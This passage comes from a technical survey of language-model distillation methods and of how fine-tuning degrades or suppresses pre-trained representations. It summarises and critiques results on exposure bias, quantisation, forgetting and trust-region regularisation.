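A teacher that is a language model can continue any prefix, so it avoids that problem, but it may still predict poorly after student text that is unlike its own. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this "reversed exposure bias". They speak of "dual exposure biases" because off-policy distillation has the ordinary kind and on-policy distillation has the reversed kind.

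Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They show that a 4-billion-parameter student gives its own tokens higher probabilities than the teacher does, and conclude that the teacher mostly discourages the student instead of guiding it. But on average, any model gives its own samples a higher log-probability than a different model gives them, so the result would also hold for a perfectly reliable teacher. They also show that the teacher's predictions after student text differ more from its predictions after its own text as the text gets longer. This proves that the context affects the predictions, but not that the predictions get worse.

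*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) provides a more direct test by measuring how often the teacher reaches the right answer when it takes over from a partial student solution. After a short student prefix, the teacher is far more accurate than the student. As the prefix gets longer, the teacher's accuracy drops rapidly towards the student's level. By then its feedback is of little use, at least for reaching a correct answer.

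The same paper tests which tokens the student learns from, using a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Training on only the first 30% of each output worked at least as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% taught the student very little. The teacher may be unreliable, or early decisions may matter more because the opening of a solution often determines the method. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

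The proposed remedy, importance-weighted on-policy distillation, gives later tokens less weight once the two models have begun to disagree. Let $g_k$ be the absolute difference between their log-probabilities for token $k$. The weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t} g_k}{\sum_{k<T} g_k}$$

For a five-token output whose first four differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.40 and 0. The large difference at the third token lowers the weights of the fourth and fifth.

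The formula comes only loosely from theory. If each update can move the student only a limited distance, the best reachable distribution is proportional to

$$p_S(y)\left(\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This favours prefixes that the teacher also finds likely. Used directly as weights, however, these ratios damaged training at $\alpha = 0.1$ and above, and at smaller values they roughly matched ordinary on-policy distillation. The version that works replaces the ratio with its logarithm, ignores the sign of each difference and rescales the result for each output.

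With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, accuracy on AIME 2025 after ten updates was 49.3% with the weights and 42.4% without them. By the end of training the lead had shrunk to 1.7 points (49.7% against 48.0%), so the method mostly makes learning faster. On average over five mathematics and programming tests, the lead was 3.5 points after ten updates and 1.8 at the end.

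### Backtracking and stitching

Wang, Yan and colleagues let the student make mistakes but ask the teacher to continue only from text that it still finds plausible. Their method, MOTAB, prepares a training set in three stages:

1. The student writes a solution step by step. After each step, the teacher computes a value $V$, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the step's tokens. The solution continues as long as $V$ stays above a threshold, which is lower where the teacher itself is uncertain.
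2. When a step falls below the threshold, the method looks back for the step with the largest drop in $V$ that followed an acceptable one. The teacher writes a new continuation from just before that step.
3. The training example joins the student's text, including the bad step, to a word such as "However" and then the teacher's continuation.

Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and four steps have values of 0.62, 0.58, 0.35 and 0.22. The fourth step triggers the correction, but the largest drop came at the third, so the teacher starts again after the second. The student learns from a text that contains its own third and fourth steps, then "However", then the teacher's replacement for both. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on such texts shows the student how to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes.

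With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student trained with MOTAB averaged 66.6% on competition mathematics, compared with 52.8% for fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions and 59.4% for speculative distillation, the best competing method. Speculative distillation replaces a student's step with the teacher's whenever the teacher assigns it too low a probability, so the student trains on few of its own errors. With the larger gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, MOTAB outperformed speculative distillation by 2.5 points.

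Removing any part of the method lowered accuracy. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 34.2% to 30.8% without backtracking, and to 32.1% when the training text left out the student's faulty steps. The test has 30 problems with eight attempts each, so these drops amount to eight and five fewer correct answers out of 240.

The comparison with on-policy distillation is more informative about reversed exposure bias. It used a teacher with 8 billion parameters and a student with 1.7 billion.

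| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher solutions | 18.8 | 21.3 | 69.0 |
| Speculative distillation | 20.4 | 22.1 | 71.4 |
| On-policy distillation (top-k version) | 32.9 | 30.4 | 79.2 |
| MOTAB | 33.8 | 31.7 | 79.0 |

The last two rows are nearly equal. If student prefixes seriously degraded the teacher's feedback, on-policy distillation should have done worse. MOTAB's advantage here is practical, because its training needs less memory and time and the two models do not have to share a vocabulary.

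### Replaying the teacher's prefixes

Agents are models that work over several turns and call tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. On-policy distillation is expensive for them because every update requires fresh tool calls. Liao and colleagues avoid these calls with ReOPD, which replays recorded teacher runs. ReOPD cuts a recorded run at some turn, and the student writes its own action for that turn. The teacher scores each token of the action, but ReOPD never executes it. The recorded run stays in a fixed pool for later updates. The student trains on its own tokens within the turn, but all earlier turns come from the teacher.

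They describe the resulting trade-off with a bound. Let $d_t$ be the distribution of histories that the student would reach by itself at turn $t$, and $\rho_t$ the distribution used in training. For each prompt,

$$|\text{ideal loss} - \text{actual loss}| \le \sum_{t} \left( 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t, \rho_t) + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho_t}\left[e_t(h)\right] \right)$$

$B$ is the largest possible loss, and TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The error $e_t(h)$ is the change in the loss when the teacher's prediction replaces an ideal one. Fully on-policy training makes the first term zero but may query the teacher on histories where $e_t$ is large. Replay keeps $e_t$ small but makes the first term larger. The bound explains this trade-off, but we can't use it to find the best balance because the ideal predictions are unknown.

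At the first turn, the history is just the prompt and the two terms do not conflict, so ReOPD concentrates on early turns. It chooses turn $t$ with probability proportional to $0.6^t$. In a run with many turns, the first turn gets 40% of the training, the second 24% and the third 14%. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests with a Python tool.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student | Fine-tuning on teacher runs | On-policy distillation | ReOPD |
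|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5 | Qwen3-4B | 46.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.7 | Qwen3-4B | not reported | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.7 | Qwen3-8B | not reported | 56.5 | 56.8 |

ReOPD ran at least four times as fast per rollout and made no tool calls during training. The recorded runs required no extra computation because the teacher's own reinforcement learning had already produced them. On question answering with a search engine, the two methods scored almost the same, at 40.5% and 40.6% with one teacher and 39.0% and 39.1% with another.

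Liao and colleagues expect replay to help most when the gap between teacher and student is wide, but the table doesn't clearly show this. ReOPD gained 2.1 points with a teacher of the student's own size and only 1.4 with the largest. The 4B student trained with ReOPD was also less accurate under the best teacher than under either of the others. A separate test fits the idea of reliability better. With the 8B model as the teacher, replaying its own runs worked best, and replaying stronger models' runs produced worse students. The stronger models' runs presumably contained fewer mistakes, but they were less like what the teacher would have written.

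### Correcting only the first error

Correcting the student's text at the first mistake is another way to keep the teacher working with text familiar to it. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents with a method named SCoRe. After a short period of ordinary imitation, the student attempts a task alone. If the answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest faulty step and rewrites only that step, and the student continues from there, up to five times. A run enters the training set only if it ends in a correct answer, which indirectly checks the teacher's corrections.

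The student first fine-tunes on these runs, most of which it wrote itself. Reinforcement learning then starts from the correct prefix just before each original error. Because the remaining task is shorter, the reward is less noisy. The student also receives a partial reward for reproducing the teacher's correction and a smaller one for only avoiding the original error.

For SCoRe, Lyu and colleagues bound the extra cost of a run of $H$ steps by $H\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$ for behaviour cloning. At 20 steps and an error rate of 0.01, that is 0.2 against 1.9. However, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the teacher's states in the behaviour cloning bound and on the student's own states in the SCoRe bound. If each error adds one point, a rate of $\varepsilon$ on the student's own states gives a total of $H\varepsilon$ almost by definition. The bound doesn't show that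 training on corrected runs achieves such a low rate.

In experiments on 12 benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter student roughly matched its 72-billion-parameter teacher and did much better than when it was trained with behaviour cloning or standard reinforcement learning. The final reinforcement learning stage does not depend on imitation, so the corrections may not explain the whole result.

### Reducing exposure bias without student outputs

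All these methods need the student to write text during training or data collection. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, report that a simple change to off-policy distillation also reduces exposure bias. The student trains on text by the teacher, with a loss that combines two kinds of target:

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{hard}}$$

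The soft loss compares the student with the teacher's full next-token distribution. The hard loss is the ordinary likelihood loss on the one token that the teacher sampled. ($\lambda$ is now the weight of the soft loss, and no data are on-policy.)

The benefit is surprising because the hard label contains less information than the soft label. With forward KL and unlimited data, the two losses have the same minimum. In practice, the mixture beat the soft loss alone on benchmarks, although the student matched the teacher less well on the teacher's own text. The improvement appeared only on student prefixes. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues define exposure bias as the student's divergence from the teacher on student prefixes minus that on teacher prefixes. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the drop in this difference was larger than the rise in error on teacher text.

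Their explanation divides positions into two kinds. At a "bridge", such as a plus sign in a calculation, one token is right and a mistake ruins what follows. At a "garden", such as the choice between "excellent" and "great", several tokens will do. To make this precise, they define the sensitivity $\kappa(a \mid s)$ as the extra loss that results from forcing token $a$ after prefix $s$ and letting the teacher write the rest. With $\Delta(a \mid s)$ for the difference between the student's and the teacher's probability, exposure bias is at most the average over teacher prefixes of

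$$\sum_a \kappa(a \mid s)\,|\Delta(a \mid s)| + C\Big(\sum_a |\Delta(a \mid s)|\Big)^2$$

where $C$ is a constant. Suppose the student gives a wrong minus sign 0.02 too much probability, with a sensitivity of 10. This contributes 0.2 to the first sum. An excess of 0.20 on "great" with a sensitivity of 0.1 contributes only 0.02. Hard labels push probability onto a single token, which helps at bridges, while soft labels preserve the variety that is harmless in gardens.

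Versions that adapt the mixture to the position outperformed both off-policy and on-policy methods on seven main pairs of models, and cut the resources used in training by a factor of 9.7. The reason for the improvement is less certain. Hard labels may merely have sharpened the student's predictions, which would also lower exposure bias, because a student with sharper predictions strays less often at every kind of position.

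Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, improve off-policy distillation by comparing the two models' intermediate layers as well as their outputs. They use the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer's representation $h^{(l)}$:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(l)})$$

The result is a provisional next-token distribution, which can be compared between models even when their representations differ in size. For the smallest GPT-2, layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are trained to match layers 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 of the teacher. The loss adds the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over these pairs to the usual loss on the final output.

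Dhakal and colleagues used the same training data, GPT-2 teacher and five test sets as Gu and colleagues. The two papers report the same average score for the teacher and the same average score for ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller student, so their results are comparable. The table gives average Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference answers.

| Student | Ordinary fine-tuning | DistillLens | MiniLLM |
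|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120M | 16.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2, 340M | 22.3 | 23.7 | 24.1 |

The teacher scores 23.5. DistillLens scores within half a point of MiniLLM, although its student generates no text during training. Better imitation on fixed text can therefore work nearly as well as on-policy training on this test. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that their main setup leaves the mismatch between training and inference prefixes unchanged.

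### Reasoning models with very low precision

On-policy distillation is well suited to quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Below about three bits per weight, a model needs further training to work at all. The standard method is off-policy distillation, with the original 16-bit model as the teacher. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, found that this restores performance much better on short answers than on long ones. Across four small models at 2.79 and 1.88 bits, it recovered 82% of the original performance on short-answer questions but only 35% on MATH-500.

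They attribute the gap to exposure bias. Rounding the weights changes every prediction slightly, and over a long solution the altered tokens move the model further and further from the text it was trained on. On MATH-500, for example, 70% of outputs from Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits ended in repeated phrases and 95% reached the length limit without finishing, compared with 12% and 27% for the original model.

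Chen, Liu and colleagues then added a stage of on-policy distillation. The quantised model writes solutions using its low-precision weights, and the 16-bit teacher scores every token. For Qwen3-0.6B, the added stage cut the repetition rate to 17% and the share of unfinished outputs to 53%. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | 16 bits | 2.79 bits, off-policy | 2.79 bits, with on-policy stage | 1.88 bits, off-policy | 1.88 bits, with on-policy stage |
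|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.2 | 10.4 | 24.2 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4 | 19.6 | 45.6 | 8.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.8 | 39.8 | 54.4 | 2.2 | 36.0 |
| Falcon3-1B | 23.0 | 16.0 | 19.2 | 12.4 | 16.2 |

The extra stage took only a few hundred updates, and it improved reasoning substantially more than further off-policy distillation with the same data and number of updates. It can't replace the off-policy stage, because after simple rounding the models gave almost no correct answers, so there was nothing useful to sample. Part of the gain may come from the reward for correct answers that Chen, Liu and colleagues added to the teacher's feedback. The teacher was the same network at full precision for every model except Qwen3-0.6B, whose teacher was Qwen3-1.7B.

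## How fine-tuning degrades pre-trained representations

The remedies described so far mainly aim to improve the text a model generates. But a model that does well on its new task can still lose pre-trained features that other tasks need. Aghajanyan and colleagues call this loss representational collapse.

### Why distance is not enough

Aghajanyan and colleagues reject measuring damage by how far the representations have moved from their pre-trained values, because adding a constant to every representation changes that distance without losing any information.

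The toy model from the first section, in which the second entry of each vector tracks tense, shows that the distance a vector moves doesn't measure how much information it loses. Suppose fine-tuning adds 10 to both entries of every vector. Each vector moves by 14.1, but a probe for tense works as well as before once its threshold moves from 0 to 10. If fine-tuning instead sets the second entry to zero, the three example vectors move by only 0.4 to 0.6, but the information about tense in that entry is lost.

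Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* that rotating or rescaling all the vectors is as harmless as shifting them. They instead ask how well a simple function can reconstruct the old representations from the new ones. If fine-tuning only added 10 to every coordinate, for example, subtracting 10 would restore them exactly. The function has to be simple because a large enough network could reconstruct the old vectors even after severe damage.

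Aghajanyan and colleagues used probes because the more direct measure, mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), is hard to estimate for long vectors.

### Three probe tests

The experiments used RoBERTa, a model that reads a whole text at once and learned by filling in hidden words. The tasks came from GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests. The model must judge whether a film review is favourable (SST-2), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether one text implies another (RTE). R3F, R4F and SMART are fine-tuning methods that limit how much the model's predictions change when its input changes slightly.

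| Test | Fine-tuning | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | SST-2 only | Six other GLUE tasks | Standard fine-tuning did worse than R3F, R4F and SMART |
| Chain | SST-2, then QNLI, QQP and RTE | SST-2 after each stage | Accuracy fell with standard fine-tuning and varied much less with R4F |
| Cycle | The same four tasks, three times over | Each task just before the model trains on it | R4F kept the representations more useful |

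In each test, the network stays frozen while a new linear layer learns the probe task.

The transfer test comes closest to the definition, but it compares fine-tuning methods only with each other. Without the original RoBERTa in the comparison, we can't tell whether any of the methods degraded the pre-trained representations, or by how much. The chain test compares earlier and later states of one model, but that model had just trained on SST-2, so the later drop may be a loss of what SST-2 training added rather than what pre-training provided. The chain was also long, as the settings allow about 150,000 updates after the SST-2 stage.

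In the cycle test, probe accuracy should rise after the first round because the model has by then trained on every task. The difference between methods is the informative result, and it favours R4F.

In all of the tests, RoBERTa received a new output layer for each task and produced a single label instead of generating text, so the results don't show whether collapse makes generated text worse or makes it harder for a model to recover from its own errors. Training a model to predict the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands at every position may also preserve more information than training it to choose between two labels. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned a generator, BART, to write summaries, but they compared the summaries' scores and did not probe BART's representations.

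### How a new output layer distorts features

The probes show a difference between methods but not how the damage arises. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain one mechanism with a network of two linear layers. The pre-trained layer $B$ turns an input $x$ into features, and a new output layer $v$, the head, turns the features into a prediction $v^\top B x$. Linear probing trains only the head. Fine-tuning trains both layers. With squared error and a target $y$, the gradient for the pre-trained layer on one example is

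$$\nabla_B L = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

The damage then develops in four steps:

1. The new head starts at random values or zero, so its first predictions are badly wrong.
2. As the head begins to learn, the error also changes $B$. Every change is a multiple of $x^\top$, so it affects only directions that the training inputs cover. For an input $u$ at right angles to all of them, $x^\top u = 0$ and the features $Bu$ stay the same.
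3. The head and the features adjust together until they fit the training data.
4. The head now suits the altered features. An input from an uncovered direction still has its old features, so the head gives the wrong output for it.

For example, suppose the pre-trained feature is $x_1 + x_2$ and the correct output is twice that, so the head only has to learn to multiply by 2. Suppose also that all the training inputs have $x_2 = 0$.

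| Training | Final head | Final feature | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 2 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probing | 2 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | 1.25 | $1.60x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 1.25 |

Fine-tuning fits the training data perfectly because the head (1.25) times the weight on $x_1$ (1.60) equals 2. But the weight on $x_2$ never changed, so the smaller head gives 1.25 where the answer is 2. These values follow because gradient descent with very small steps keeps the square of the head minus the square of the weight on $x_1$ constant, here at −1.

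Kumar and colleagues' general proof relies on the same property. Features in uncovered directions never change, so only a head close to the correct one can map them to the right outputs. If the head moves that far from a poor starting point, the features of the training inputs must also have changed a lot, and the model then gets those inputs wrong. Fine-tuning therefore produces errors on some inputs throughout training, so early stopping can't fully solve the problem. The proof's lower bound on the error falls to zero if the head starts out correct, which suggests training the head first by linear probing and then fine-tuning the whole network.

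Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on image classifiers. One classifier learned to recognise bears from pictures of black bears and sloth bears, and its shifted test used pictures of brown bears and polar bears. The table gives accuracy averaged over six datasets for familiar data and ten for shifted data.

| Training | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
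| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was largest when classifiers trained on sketches had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. Fine-tuning reached 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

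Fine-tuning scored higher than linear probing in two cases, both consistent with the theory. When the test data closely resembled the training data, as with a near copy of the CIFAR-10 image set, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. When a weaker pre-trained network supplied poor features, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animal pictures and linear probing 66%.

The direct measurement of distortion is less clear. On the animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model the features in uncovered directions would not move at all. A deep network uses the same weights for all images, so fine-tuning on familiar images also changes the features of shifted ones. These figures are also plain distances, which don't show whether information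 was lost. Starting from a better head had a much larger effect. After linear probing, fine-tuning moved both sets of features less than a tenth as far.

How far this applies to language models depends on whether the head is new. RoBERTa had a new head for each GLUE task, so distortion may well have contributed to Aghajanyan and colleagues' results. A language model fine-tuned to write text usually keeps its pre-trained output layer, which already gives sensible predictions. This makes the first step in the argument much weaker, so the theory predicts less distortion. The second step still applies, since a narrow set of training texts leaves many directions uncovered.

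### Forgetting, crowding and other kinds of collapse

Representational collapse differs from forgetting, which is a loss of performance, because it reduces what the representations can support. Razdaibiedina and colleagues measure collapse independently of how well the model still performs its pre-training task. A model can forget without collapsing if only the route from its representations to its output has changed. In the toy model, a new output layer that does not use the second entry would stop the model from writing in the right tense, but a probe would still find the tense. The published version of Aghajanyan and colleagues' paper cites a 2020 finding that RoBERTa-style models can forget how to fill in hidden words without doing worse on the task they are fine-tuned for.

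In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) studied generators that use one matrix both to read tokens and to score them. They found that likelihood training pushed most of the learned word vectors into a narrow cone, so that they all pointed in similar directions. The likelihood gradient may explain this, because each update pushes the vectors of all tokens except the reference away from the current hidden representation. A rare token is almost never the reference, so its vector receives little besides these pushes. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) traces the problem to rare tokens and reports that freezing their vectors during training reduced it for the whole vocabulary.

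Representations can lie in a narrow cone without losing information. After the harmless shift by 10 in the toy model, every pair of example vectors has a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, but the vectors still encode tense. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that representations in almost all layers of BERT and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone before any fine-tuning, and that two random words in GPT-2's last layer have a cosine similarity close to 1. Fine-tuning also does not always produce a cone. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) found that BART's word vectors kept their shape during fine-tuning, although those of a model trained from scratch did not.

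Neural collapse is a pattern in classifiers that continue training after they have fitted all their examples. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes how the last-layer representations of each class converge to a single point, while the centres of the classes spread as far apart as possible. This separation can help the classifier. But if a sentiment classifier gives every favourable review the same vector, no probe on that layer can tell which of those reviews are in the past tense. Complete neural collapse would be an extreme case of representational collapse for those examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found settings in which greater collapse on the training data was associated with worse results on test data and on new tasks.

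*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that model collapse is the decline of generative models trained on the output of generative models. Despite the similar name, it is a different subject from representational collapse.

### Several rounds of post-training

Developers of large language models rarely stop after one round of fine-tuning. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues examined what happens to the representations over several rounds. They use "collapse" in the geometric sense, and one of their main measures is the effective rank. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance of the hidden states that lies along direction $i$, and there are $d$ directions, the normalised effective rank is

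$$\frac{1}{d}\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

It equals 1 when the variance is spread evenly. With two directions and a 90–10 split, it is 0.69.

Most of the models Liu and colleagues trained had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and used LoRA. After each stage, they ran the model on the same 12,000 texts and measured its hidden states. They then gave each checkpoint a small, fixed amount of training on a task it had not seen. The table follows Qwen2.5-1.5B through one sequence of training stages. The refresh is a short extra round of training on general instruction data.

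| After stage | Score on target tasks | Effective rank | Average cosine similarity | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 54.2 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 70.1 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | not reported | 0.64 | 0.14 | 65.2 |

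The model improved at its target tasks overall but became harder to teach new tasks. The new-task score fell most after safety training, although effective rank fell by 0.05, the same amount as after mathematics training. Safety training also had the highest collapse scores and the lowest new-task scores in a comparison of four models, one of which had 7 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues argue that a low effective rank predicts trouble with later learning. If a new task depends on a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary, the model needs either more examples to pick up the signal or larger weight changes, which can interfere with what it has already learned.

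The table is consistent with this, but six checkpoints from one sequence can't establish it. Effective rank and the new-task score both fell during training, so anything else that changed steadily would correlate with them just as well. The paper describes a regression meant to separate these factors but gives no coefficients, and its tables have no error bars.

The refresh is better evidence because it is an intervention. It restored 0.06 of the 0.16 lost in effective rank and 4.5 of the 10.3 points lost on the new task. But general instruction data may have helped with the new task directly. A falling effective rank also doesn't show that information has disappeared. Liu and colleagues note that, in some layers, different kinds of text were at least as easy to separate after mathematics and code training as before.

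### Fast suppression and slow decay

Luo, Lee and colleagues tracked behaviour and representations separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (November 2026). Nobody knows exactly which features a model needs for natural text, so they used an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols, which expands into a pair of lower-level symbols. These expand in the same way, producing 16 tokens after four rounds. Each symbol has six possible expansions, which act as synonyms.

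Luo and colleagues pre-trained a small transformer on this grammar for a million updates, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol. This resembles fine-tuning a French model on texts that always use "regardent" and never "observent". The new data contain no examples of the deleted rules, but nothing that contradicts them either.

Before fine-tuning, about half of the expansions in the model's output used rules that would later be deleted. That share soon fell to nearly zero. The rules closest to the tokens disappeared first, and each higher level took roughly 1.7 times as long as the one below it.

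Luo and colleagues replaced a kept expansion in the input with a deleted synonym and found that the hidden states for the two inputs stayed almost identical long after the model had stopped using the deleted rules in its output. When deleted rules appeared in the context, the model also still predicted a permitted continuation almost as well as possible. Both abilities broke down at about the same time, after orders of magnitude more updates than it took for the deleted rules to disappear from the output.

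Luo and colleagues attribute the slow stage to noise. Each update uses a small random batch of data, so it has a random component as well as a consistent one. With Adam, the optimiser they used, the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate $\eta$. If the updates all point the same way, the weights move a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to $1/\eta$. Updates in random directions mostly cancel, so the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$ and the number of steps needed is proportional to $1/\eta^2$.

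Tripling the learning rate should thus suppress behaviour three times as fast and make representations decay nine times as fast. Results at three learning rates matched this prediction. In another test, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The share of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented this decay. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, made the representations start to decay sooner.

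This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' theory. In the grammar experiments, the output layer was already trained, so the model could change its behaviour without moving its features far. Kumar and colleagues' classifiers started with an untrained head, and the consistent part of the gradient damaged the features.

Luo and colleagues found a similar order of events in natural language, but with a much shorter delay. They pre-trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped generating French well before 100 updates. To track its representations, they compared hidden states for normal French sentences and for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became much more alike only after about 100 updates, a sign that the model was losing its ability to encode the meaning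 of French sentences. By then it had been fine-tuned on about 3 million tokens, or 0.1% of the number used in pre-training. An English–Turkish model gave similar results.

The evidence from existing large models is more limited. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files that all followed one convention for indentation or string formatting. They saw the same separation only in some cases.

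### Whether fine-tuning erases knowledge

A lower score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model has lost the underlying knowledge, because the score measures behaviour, which can change before the knowledge is lost. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is why other researchers have recovered supposedly removed abilities from language models by using different prompts or hidden representations. After safety training, a model that no longer produces harmful output may therefore still have the features needed to produce it.

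However, prompting does not reliably show whether a model has lost knowledge. When Luo and colleagues gave the grammar model the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it completed the second half almost entirely with kept rules, even though its representations were intact. A researcher relying on such prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

After 100 updates on English, the bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately when retrained on bilingual text. After 1,000 updates or more, it needed nearly as much training as a model that had never seen French. So fine-tuning can erase knowledge, and in this small model it did so quickly. But slow relearning doesn't prove erasure. In the grammar experiments, relearning had already begun to slow because the model first had to undo the suppression, even though a probe could still read the deleted rules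 almost perfectly.

By these standards, Aghajanyan and colleagues' chain test is evidence that the representations really changed, because it measured them directly with a probe. It does not show whether a little retraining would have restored what the probe missed. The delay that Luo and colleagues reported applies to fine-tuning that narrows the data. When they replaced one level of the grammar with new rules, the model went through a phase of forgetting and relearning, and they leave a full analysis of this case to later work. Much practical fine-tuning both teaches new associations and leaves old ones out.

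## Keeping representations close to the pre-trained model

Fine-tuning damages representations by changing them, so most remedies limit how much it can change the model. Some constrain the weights, others the hidden representations or the predictions. The best-known early methods came from trust-region optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the model.

### From trust regions to random noise

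Aghajanyan and colleagues state the idea as a constrained problem. Let $f$ be the part of the network that computes the representation, with weights $\theta_f$, and let $p(f)$ be the distribution of representations over all inputs. Each update $\Delta\theta$ should solve

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} L(\theta + \Delta\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(p(f(\cdot\,;\theta_f))\,\|\,p(f(\cdot\,;\theta_f + \Delta\theta_f))\big) = \epsilon$$

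The update lowers the loss as far as possible while moving the distribution of representations by a small fixed amount $\epsilon$. Nobody can compute this distribution for vectors with hundreds of entries, so practical methods constrain the model's predictions instead.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, added two terms to the task loss. With $g$ for the output layer, the first is

$$\lambda \max_{\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}_S\big(g(f(x))\,\|\,g(f(\tilde{x}))\big)$$

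Here $x$ is the sequence of token embeddings, and $\mathrm{KL}_S$ adds the KL divergences in both directions. The term is small if no tiny change to the embeddings can alter the prediction much. Finding the worst change takes an adversarial search:

1. Add a little random noise to the embeddings.
2. Compute how the divergence between the two predictions responds to each entry of the noise.
3. Move the noise in the direction that raises the divergence, staying within $\epsilon$.
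4. Update the weights to lower both the task loss and the divergence at this point.

SMART's second term compares the model's predictions on unchanged inputs with those made using a running average of its earlier weights. Only this term is strictly a trust region, because it compares the model before and after an update. It limits how fast the model changes more than how far it moves overall. The average starts at the pre-trained weights but follows the model, so many small steps can still take the model far from where it started.

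Tests with BERT suggest that the two terms largely duplicate each other. On RTE, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2% with both terms or the first alone, and to 70.8% with the second alone. On MNLI, a much larger test of the same skill, it rose from 84.5% to 85.6% with both terms, 85.4% with the first alone and 84.8% with the second alone.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar search but looks for the noise that most raises the task loss. This trains the model to give the right label to disturbed inputs, whereas SMART only penalises a change of prediction. FreeLB runs several search steps and combines the weight gradients from all of them in one update. It raised the overall GLUE score of a BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of a larger RoBERTa model from 88.5 to 88.8.

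Aghajanyan and colleagues dropped both the search and SMART's second term. Their method, R3F, just draws random noise $z$ from a normal or uniform distribution:

$$L_{\text{R3F}} = L + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(g(f(x))\,\|\,g(f(x+z))\big)$$

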